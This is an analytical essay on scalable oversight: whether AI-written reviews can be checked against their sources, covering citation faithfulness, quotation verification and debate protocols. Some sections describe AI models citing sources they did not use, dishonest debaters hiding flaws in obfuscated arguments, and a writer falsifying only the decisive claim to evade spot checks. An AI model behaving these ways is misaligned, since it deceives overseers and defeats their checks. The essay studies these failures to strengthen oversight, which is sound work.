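# Is checking AI text against its sources an easier case of scalable oversight?

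## What it means to oversee a text by its sources

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a supervisor judge AI work it could not fully check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the work may be a proof, a large program or a long report. Much of the literature also uses the term for the problem these methods address. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

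The problem already matters in training. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Someone deciding whether to act on a finished AI report faces the same difficulty. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the proposed methods share the idea of reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For instance, a second AI might help the rater, or two AIs might argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

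Work can be hard to check because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so most of the evidence on these methods comes from experiments.

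Overseeing an AI's report on a set of documents looks like a promising special case of scalable oversight, because the documents already exist and the supervisor can open them to check the report. With a weather forecast, nobody can look up the answer yet. But it is not obvious whether access to the sources makes oversight easier, or for which kinds of statement.

### A review of 40 trials

Suppose that a hospital asks an AI to review the evidence on a new drug for chronic back pain. The AI reads 40 trial reports of 6,000 words each, 240,000 words in all, and writes a review. At 240 words a minute, a person would need 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, to read the reports once. (The speed is an ordinary one. Bowman and colleagues allow 15 to 30 minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, which comes to between 167 and 333 words a minute.) The doctor who has to decide whether to rely on the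 review has perhaps an hour. Among its sentences are these:

| Kind of claim | Sentence in the review |
|---|---|
| Quotation | The report of trial 12 states that "pain scores fell by 1.4 points in the treated group". |
| Paraphrase | In trial 23, patients over 65 benefited less than younger patients. |
| Synthesis | The drug's effect fades with time, since trials of six months or more found smaller benefits than short ones. |
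| Negative claim | None of the 40 trials reports liver damage. |
| Count | In 9 of the 40 trials, more than a fifth of the patients dropped out. |

The quotation and the paraphrase each concern one report. The synthesis draws on many reports, and perhaps no single report states it. The negative claim and the count concern all 40 reports, including those that contain nothing to quote.

### Faithful, true and correctly cited

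A text is source-faithful if it attributes to its sources only what they say or support, whether or not the sources are true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a test for a single sentence. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set *P* of source passages if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". Support includes simple inference. For example, a paragraph that says George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't give his age. The test doesn't assess whether the paragraph is right, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

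Medicine has many cases where that separation matters. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started from 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. They recalculated 3,902 of the pooled results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect flipped in 8.4% of these results, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. A reviewer who copied every number correctly from a fabricated trial would have written a review that was faithful to its source but had a worthless conclusion, and comparing the review with the trial report could not have exposed the problem.

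A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news article about the London mayoral race that never mentions the year of the election. One system's summary correctly added "2016". They call this a factual hallucination and favour tolerating such additions where they improve the summary. That seems reasonable for a newspaper reader, but it makes a supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor can no longer confirm the summary's accuracy from the article alone and has to look elsewhere.

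Citation correctness is narrower than source-faithfulness because it concerns only whether a cited passage supports the claim it is attached to. The statement about patients over 65 may describe trial 23 accurately but cite trial 32. Conversely, every citation in the review may be correct while an uncited sentence is invented.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, add a further property, citation faithfulness. They study systems that fetch documents and then write an answer that cites them. They call a citation faithful if the document is among those the system fetched, supports the claim, and causally influenced it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the fetched documents gives it as Berlin. Most models would answer "Berlin" without any document. If the model answers from memory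 and then cites the document because it happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks exactly like a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

To look for it, they took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, added them to the end of another document and asked the question again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that article, alongside others, for who played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it came from an unrelated question. The 57% is a share of altered documents, not of citations as the paper's abstract presents it. Those documents were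 chosen as likely to be cited, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens with ordinary citations.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, later repeated the test on a small open model and found lower rates, from 9.1% to 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 2.9% on web text. They also mention an innocent explanation. Once someone has pasted the words into a document, the document does contain them, and a model instructed to answer from its documents may just be following that instruction.

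Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid that ambiguity by replacing a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the fetched passages and asking again. A model that still gave the original value had used its memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could test, and the four largest models attached citations to such claims about as readily as to the rest. Automatic checkers trained to decide whether one text implies another identified these claims no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking for support cannot, by its structure, show where a claim came from.

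The experiment does not quite show that, because after the swap the cited passage no longer contained the date in the claim, and anyone who compared the two would have marked the citation as incorrect. The checkers failed to recognize that the passage did not support the claim. The structural argument holds for unaltered sources, where the model's memory and the passage agree, so the text does not reveal which one the model used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further and treats faithfulness as something that can be established only by examining the model's internal workings.

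This probably matters less to the doctor than it first appears. If the report of trial 23 shows a smaller benefit in patients over 65, the review's sentence is accurate however the model arrived at it. Citation faithfulness matters more for judging how far to trust the sentences nobody checks, because a system that settles on an answer first and then looks for matching passages may well miss the trials that contradict it.

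### What the judge lacks

The judge is the person or model that has to decide whether a claim is right. A judge who has not read what the AI has read has an information gap, and one who has the same material but cannot reason about it as well has a skill gap. The 1,000 minutes of reading are an information gap, which the doctor could close with time alone. Even after reading every page, the doctor may still have a skill gap when judging the sentence about the drug's fading effect. The longer trials may have enrolled sicker patients, and telling that explanation from a fading effect takes some statistical training.

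Experimenters can deliberately give a judge less ability than the models advising it, or less access to the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes a set-up in which a stronger model argues before a weaker judge from one in which the same model plays every part and only the judge lacks the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) sorts its tasks similarly. In some, the advisers see an article that the judge does not, while in others everyone sees the same material but the judge is less capable than the advisers.

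One study by Bowman and colleagues involved something of both gaps. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, which was too little time to read it. They also answered specialist exam questions that they could read in full. On the exam questions they partly lacked knowledge rather than reasoning, so the two gaps are not sharply distinct. When participants could question an unreliable chat assistant, they beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points and their unaided scores by up to 36. The study left out one person from each group of five. Without help, these two had scored 84% and 89%, against 57% and 49% for the others, and had done better than the model, so the gap hardly existed for them.

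Michael and colleagues relied on an information gap alone. Their judges never saw the story, and because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was of almost no use. Michael and colleagues call this a limited notion of an expertise gap and do not know whether their results would carry over to differences in reasoning skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also argues that withholding a text from judges is a poor way to simulate superhuman AI's advantage, since such AI would presumably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge together.

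This criticism seems right when the experiments are treated as forecasts about superhuman AI. It has less force for texts about sources, because unread pages are a large part of the doctor's actual difficulty, and an experiment with a hidden text reproduces that part fairly directly.

### Four meanings of "easier"

The claim that sources make oversight easier could mean several things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

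Checking AI text against its sources could be easier in the sense that each claim takes less work to check. If the review gives the exact location of the quotation from trial 12, the doctor may need a minute to look it up, compared with 25 minutes to read the whole report.

"Easier" could mean fewer wrong verdicts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim even when done correctly from how often the human does the check incorrectly. Suppose a check lets through 2% of false claims when done correctly, and the doctor makes a mistake in 3% of checks. Then at most 5% of false claims get through. Displaying the passage more clearly might reduce the doctor's mistakes, but it wouldn't fix a check that looks for the wrong thing. There is also a trade-off between work and accuracy, which is why Michael and colleagues deducted a small penalty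 from a judge's score for each extra round of argument.

Another meaning is that the work grows more slowly as the number of sources increases. With 400 trials instead of 40, reading everything would take 10,000 minutes, while looking up the quotation from trial 12 would still take one minute. But the sentence about liver damage would now be a claim about ten times as many reports. If Bodkin and colleagues are right that volume is the more immediate danger, this growth matters more than how long any single check takes.

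Finally, "easier" could mean that a writer who wants to mislead the checker is less likely to succeed. Suppose the review contains 200 claims and the doctor checks 20 at random. If a careless writer got 20 claims wrong, the doctor will find at least one error about nine times in ten. But if a dishonest writer falsified only the claim that decides whether the hospital buys the drug, the doctor will find it only one time in ten by checking the same number of claims.

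## The argument that a pointer makes a claim cheap to check

A pointer is an exact reference to a place in a source, such as a quotation with its page number, that a checker can look up. If every sentence in the review of 40 trials came with one, the doctor would no longer have to hunt through the reports for the relevant passage. The argument that this makes oversight easier has five premises:

1. Each claim in the text comes with an exact place in a source.
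2. A machine can confirm that the passage is there.
3. The passage, read with a little of the surrounding text, shows what the source says.
4. Careful readers agree about whether the passage supports the claim.
5. The text's important claims are all of this kind.

If all five hold, a supervisor can check any important claim in minutes, however long the sources are and however capable the AI is. The claim about the AI's ability is the ambitious one. The argument is that the AI uses its ability to find the passage, and the supervisor only has to read it, because even a brilliant AI cannot add a sentence to the report of trial 12.

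A 2026 forum post, *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, proposes building AI reports this way. The AI would answer with an exact quotation that the reader could expand into the full document, and a simple second AI would check the transcription. One commenter replied that this works only if somebody has already written the fact down explicitly. The post's author agreed that this isn't the case for most of what people want from language models. So even people who like the idea doubt the fifth premise.

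When the premises do hold, a pointer saves a lot of reading. The review's sentence about trial 12 is about 20 words long. If the quoted passage and its surroundings come to 240 words, the doctor reads about 260 words instead of 240,000. The doctor would still read only 260 words if there were more reports.

But the time needed for checking grows with the length of the review. Checking 200 claims would mean reading 52,000 words, which would take more than three and a half hours. The doctor has one hour, which is enough to check about 55 claims. If the review made more than about 900 claims, reading the 40 reports would be quicker.

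### One passage or all forty reports

The certificate for a claim is the part of the evidence that is enough to settle whether the claim is true. "Some report mentions liver damage" has a very small certificate, because a single passage in one of the 40 reports proves it. "No report mentions liver damage" is a claim about every page of every report, so its certificate is the whole corpus (all the sources the claim is about).

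Forty pointers, one for each report, would be enough to check the negative claim if every report stated outright that no patient suffered liver damage. The doctor would then read about 10,000 words. But a report that never mentions the liver contains no sentence to point to, so the doctor would have to read all of it to confirm the omission.

The effort is reversed for someone trying to refute these claims. One passage about liver damage disproves "no report mentions it", while disproving "some report mentions it" requires checking all 40 reports. If the pointer for a "some" claim is bad, the doctor can therefore reject the claim as unsupported but can't conclude that it is false, because another report might support it.

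*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of claims that no short quotation could establish. The first is "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To support it with quotations, a writer would have to list the occupations of all the presidents. The second is the statistical claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

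### Reasoning that is cheap to check

A long argument with no sources is usually much harder to check than a set of quotations. Suppose the AI gives the hospital a 50-step argument that buying the drug will save money. A doctor who has confirmed 49 steps still hasn't confirmed the conclusion, because the last step may be wrong. Finding the flaw may also take as much skill as the writer had. If the doctor had instead checked 49 of 50 separate quotations, those 49 claims would be confirmed even if the last one was wrong.

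Computer-checked proofs show that reasoning can be easy to check without sources. Their authors write them in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program such as Lean tests each step. A proof can be enormously long, and its author may be far more capable than the people who rely on it, but checking it takes them little effort because the program does nearly all the checking. A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, and decide whether they express what the author set out to prove.

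The argument applies to any claim with a certificate that someone can check with little effort. A passage in a source is one kind of certificate, and a formal proof is a stronger kind. A program can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but for a quotation, a simple program can confirm only that the words appear in the source. Someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

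In mathematics, a "none" claim can also have a short certificate. "No even number above 2 is prime" covers infinitely many numbers, but the proof takes one line, because 2 divides them all. No such rule covers trial reports, so a reader who has checked 39 of them still has to read the fortieth to know what it leaves out.

### Confirming that the words are there

Some early work on pointers aimed to help the people who rate a model's answers during training. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web by typing commands. When the model issued a command to quote some text, the browser saved the text as a reference only if it appeared on the current page. Raters could then judge an answer against its references instead of researching the question themselves.

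Nakano and colleagues argue that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true. They add that it is easier to write unambiguous instructions for this task, which helps raters agree. They present these points as reasons for their design, not as measured results. They also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. The model's remaining errors of this type typically arose when it paraphrased or combined information, where a reader can't check a claim just by comparing its wording with the source's.

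Menick and colleagues went further with DeepMind's GopherCite, a model that followed each answer with the title of a document and one quotation from it. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage of the document, so the model could not misquote. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its initial training.

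Raters then decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them of the whole answer. Although every quotation was genuine, the best versions of GopherCite passed both tests on only 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation.

One question asked for the date the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. GopherCite gave a precise date in 1977 and quoted genuine lines from the poem, but those lines contained no date. With the pointer, anyone who reads the lines can reject the answer in seconds. On the factual questions, answers and paragraphs selected by human annotators scored only 83.5%, so some of the failures may reflect disagreement about what counts as support.

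Rewarding a model for quotable answers can also change what it claims. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. As Menick and colleagues point out, a true answer would have been hard to support, because a search may find no page stating that the drink does not make wings grow. A model trained this way will tend to leave out true claims that it cannot easily support with a quote, and a reader who checks every pointer will not notice the omissions.

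Another approach is to let the model write freely and compare its quotations with the source afterwards. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that quotes from 162 documents about climate storytelling. Their program first looks for an exact match, ignoring formatting and punctuation. If that fails, it looks for substantial overlap in wording, then for isolated keywords. It rated 84 of 1,340 quotations as partial or weak matches. A manual review found that 79 of these were wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6.

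That is a good record for the program's flags, but the researchers reviewed only the flagged quotations, so the number of errors among the other 1,256 is unknown. The program counted high overlap as a strong match, so a ten-word quotation that has lost the word "not" might pass because the other nine words match the original. Exact matching would catch the missing word but would also reject genuine quotations whenever the software misreads a hyphen or a column break in a PDF.

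Some content never becomes searchable text. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers and scores how closely each value matches the source. It has a component built for tables because its main text extractor handles them poorly, and it does not yet read the contents of figures. If the report of trial 12 gave its pain scores only in a graph, a program like this would have no text to match a claim against.

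These are mostly engineering problems, and I would expect them to shrink as document-reading software improves.

A harder problem is that a perfect match shows only that the words appear in the source, and a word-for-word quotation can still mislead when taken out of context.

### From quotation to free paraphrase

Researchers can time how long a quotation takes to check compared with other kinds of cited text. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) collected 480 questions, including ordinary Google searches, medical questions and questions that require combining facts from several sources. They produced five outputs for each question from the same source material. The first was a list of source snippets, and the second joined word-for-word quotations into an answer. The other three were GPT-4 rewrites of the quoted answer, with increasing freedom.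 They also tested the 2024 version of Google's Gemini and GPT-4 answers to which another tool had added citations afterwards.

Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers. They clicked to move on from each sentence once they had decided whether its citations supported everything in it, and these clicks timed the checks. No annotator checked citations for the same question in more than one of the five versions. The table leaves out the bare snippets because they are their own evidence.

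| Type of answer | Sentences without full support | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word quotations, joined together | 134 of 1,381 (9.7%) | 57 |
| Paraphrase with the same information | 145 of 1,288 (11.3%) | 60 |
| Free rewording that may shorten and infer but not add | 115 of 776 (14.8%) | 33 |
| Free rewording that may add information | 216 of 907 (23.8%) | 38 |
| GPT-4 with citations added afterwards | 520 of 920 (56.5%) | 34 |
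| Gemini in 2024 | 1,157 of 1,391 (83.2%) | 48 |

Just rewording the quotations raised the checking time per sentence by more than 40%. GPT-4 sentences with citations added afterwards took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. The times also rose among fully supported sentences, so the extra time needed to check unsupported sentences does not explain the pattern.

Two features of the experiment affect how well these times apply to other settings. Annotators were told to trust that every quotation was word-for-word, so part of the advantage of quoting depends on a machine having already confirmed the words. They also saw the relevant part of the source beside the answer, with the cited words highlighted. Unless the doctor's software displayed the source this way, the doctor would have to open a report and find the passage.

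The advantage also shrinks for whole answers. The free rewordings that added nothing were only slightly more than half as long as the quoted answers, but checking them in full took about as long or longer.

Worledge and colleagues found that only 3 of 1,383 citations attached to quotations failed to support anything in their sentence, and in all three the answer had taken the quoted words out of context. The same failure occurred in 23 of 998 citations for the free rewordings that added nothing, and in 34 of 193 for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards. These results are encouraging for a writer that is trying to be accurate, but nobody had asked GPT-4 to mislead the annotators, so they are little evidence of what would happen if a writer were looking for quotations to misuse.

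Gemini's high failure rate mostly reflects missing citations. About 84% of its unsupported sentences, or roughly 70% of everything it wrote, had no citation. A reader can see at a glance that a citation is missing, but then has to check the claim without one.

Quoting sources made answers less useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed facts about the films and their directors and left the reader to work out the answer, while a freer version began with "No". When a quoted answer received less than the top rating for usefulness, the free rewording that added nothing received the top rating 90% of the time. Worledge and colleagues reported that usefulness rose overall by as much as 200% from bare snippets to the freest text. On the 1-to-3 rating scale, the average would have had to rise from the lowest possible score to the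 highest, so the figure presumably comes from a rescaled measure.

A review made only of quotations would be quick to check, but the doctor would still have to combine the results of the 40 trials, which is what they asked the AI to do.

### Whether readers open the pointers

An easy check protects only the readers who carry it out, and most casual readers don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing data from March 2025 and found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that engagement with references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate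 references.

People check sources somewhat more when they have to write something with the material. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) reports an essay-writing experiment in which the AI showed each participant about 26 citations. When participants had to click a badge to see the source material, they clicked about four times on average.

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, and six accepted inaccuracies they had noticed. The chatbots rarely gave an exact location in the source, so researchers searched it for the chatbot's words. This failed when the chatbot had rephrased the original. One participant found nothing for "mind perception theory" and had to search for "mind perception" to find the passage.

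Better design may help, but it is easy to read too much into the evidence. In the storytelling study, Xu, Zhao and colleagues underlined quotations in green, yellow or red according to how well they matched the source. Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times with this version, compared with 3.5 times with a version that had no underlines. But 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were over the underlines themselves. Hovers over the numbered badges, which both versions had, fell to about 1.2 per person. Participants also opened slightly more source documents, 2.6 on average instead of 1.8, but with 26 people a difference that small could easily be chance.

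Pointers that nobody opens may even do harm. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing sources made people more confident in an AI's answers. Checking those sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI but did not eliminate over-reliance.

By contrast, Bölücü and colleagues logged the actions of scientists using SCILIRE to build datasets and found that they accepted or rejected most records only after looking at the supporting passages or the original paper. The average time spent on each paper ranged from 3 to 13 minutes across four projects. The scientists were going to use the data themselves, and in one project they intended to publish it. A doctor deciding whether to buy a drug, or a rater whose job is to check answers, is probably closer to these scientists than to someone glancing at a search page.

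## What a second AI adds in theory

No pointer to a passage can prove the review's sentence "None of the 40 trials reports liver damage," and checking it without help would take the doctor nearly 17 hours. But if the sentence is false, a second AI that has read the reports could find a passage that mentions liver damage and show it to the doctor, who could then reject the claim in about a minute.

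Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a training method on this kind of contest. In its simplest version, a debate has four steps:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

When two AIs debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In one example, they debate where someone should go on holiday, and one recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each AI gives the strongest reply it can find rather than everything that bears on the choice, so the judge follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument.

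The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

In theory, debate can also handle questions with too much material for the judge to read, such as a question about the whole internet. The debaters can show the judge small parts of the material, provided that they can't fake what they show. For example, a debate about how a coin landed would be useless if the coin stayed hidden. Documents meet this condition fairly well, because a program can confirm that a quoted passage is in the report.

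### What an opponent lets a judge decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to measure what debate adds. These classes group problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. The researchers replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With one adviser, it can also confirm answers to questions in NP, where every "yes" has evidence the judge can check in polynomial time. A large sudoku, for example, may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe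 it is far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce a large question to one small check. Suppose an AI states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opposing AI says which. The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The same method would work equally well on the review's count of trials in which many patients dropped out.

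But these classes don't separate easy from hard claims about 40 reports. If the reports are part of the question, a polynomial-time judge can read them all, so "some report mentions it" and "no report mentions it" are both in P. The doctor has only one hour, not the 17 needed to read them all. Later work is more useful because it counts how much the judge has to look at.

### One human judgement for a long argument

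The 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and even the honest one may need more steps than any real AI could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take. In the simplest of them, one AI writes out every step of its work, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever the work calls for human judgement. The other AI points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement however long the argument is, and the result decides the debate.

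Their main example resembles the drug review. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells an AI to find the studies, drop those with clear flaws and combine the results. Suppose the AI drops one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, human raters examine only that study. The AI wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

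The guarantee applies only to work that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. It also depends on the AIs predicting human judgements accurately. Where people disagree, as they may about a flawed study, the final result must not be too sensitive to small errors in the predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, *K*. If no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most *K* points.

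A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. In the protocol for uncertain judgements, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples of human opinion on the disputed step, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million samples. The theorem shows that the human work need not grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could run the protocol with these constants.

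### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the input (here, the reports) or the debate, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The debate can be any length, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

Let *n* be the length of the input in bits. The main theorem is that a debate judge who reads O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log *n*, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the solver a string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. So the judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that debate can decide efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge would read around 20 bits for an input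 of a million bits.

Again, one debater writes out all the work and the other names a faulty step. Here the work is a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. If the circuit has *s* operations, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits, nearly all of the total, to learn which operation the opponent disputes, then three more for that operation's two inputs and output.

The judge must also read at least log₂ *n* bits if the right answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, could ever look at fewer than 2^*ℓ* different positions. Those positions must include all *n* input bits, because otherwise a change in an input bit could reverse the right answer without the judge noticing. Letting the judge choose at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this limit by at most three bits.

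The 40 reports contain about 11.5 million bits, at six characters a word and eight bits a character. A claim that depends on all of them needs at least 24 bits, and "no report mentions liver damage" is roughly such a claim. A claim that depends on the whole of one report needs at least 19 bits. With 400 reports, the minimum for a claim that depends on all of them is 27 bits. If a circuit with 100 operations for every bit of text could decide the claim, 34 bits would be enough.

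34 bits is about four letters, which is too little to judge a medical claim from, so the doctor has to read a passage of perhaps 240 words. But the growth rate is still informative, because with ten times as many reports, the opponent's pointer gets only slightly longer and the passage stays the same length.

The theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that everyone knows the exact rule for deciding the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or the verdict depended on human judgement.

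### Flaws that nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, the first AI has to write out its whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of that work, points out that a version with steps people can judge may be far too long, perhaps as long as all the AI's training data. One shortcut is to break the argument into parts, expand only the part the opponent disputes, and repeat, but this requires the opponent to know which part to dispute.

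In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest people in their practice debates could exploit what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but neither knows where it is.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice, although a quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater argues that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Splitting the ranges further produces more and more claims, almost all of them true.

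Barnes and Christiano expected that judges could learn to reject this argument. They were more worried by physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when an iceberg melts, where they couldn't tell dishonest arguments from honest ones by their form. An honest argument may also have many steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw if there were one. This might be possible because the argument is short, for example, or because it would still hold unless many parts were wrong. For anything else, they wanted "some restricted class of arguments" in which debaters can reliably find flaws.

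### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's job. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. The prover must then pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches something a person can judge.

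Suppose that one of ten parts is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover no longer gains much by hiding the flaw from everyone.

An honest prover can win reliably only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each supporting study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has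 at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

The protocol rejects correct arguments that lack this stability. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, but the July 2026 version corrects this. The bound on the estimator's work also grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts, so splitting a claim into 40 parts at once, one for each report, would give a factor of 2^120.

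*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler choice. The first AI breaks its claim into parts and states which are true. If the opponent shows that the claim is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the first AI loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

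In the two-thirds example, if there is actually no majority, at least a quarter of the studies that the AI lists as supportive are not, so checking one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. Eleven independent random checks raise the chance above 95%. If the AI instead lists 50 supporting studies out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

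This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate because it works for each question instead of on average, and the opponent can follow the same honest strategy whatever the first AI does. Li and colleagues also prove that it is close to the best possible if human judgement can only be learned by asking for it. In that case, any method needs on the order of ρ^*d* look-ups for an argument with *d* layers.

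For "no report mentions liver damage", however, ρ is 40, because a single report can overturn the claim. Li and colleagues defend the sensitivity limit by saying that people should distrust arguments that rely on fuzzy judgements and fail after one mistake. This makes sense for an argument that a drug works, but a "none" claim is sensitive simply because of what "none" means, and a doctor who needs to know whether any report mentions liver damage can't rely on a claim that hardly any do.

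### Fewer hiding places in a closed corpus

A closed corpus, meaning a fixed, known set of documents, may offer the kind of restricted class that Barnes and Christiano wanted. If the claim about liver damage is false, a passage in one of 40 known reports shows it. An opponent that reads all 240,000 words can find that passage, whereas nobody could search through all the possible factors of RSA-2048. The opponent can also find a false quotation or a paraphrase that contradicts its report, and it can find a counting error if the writer has to name the reports it counted.

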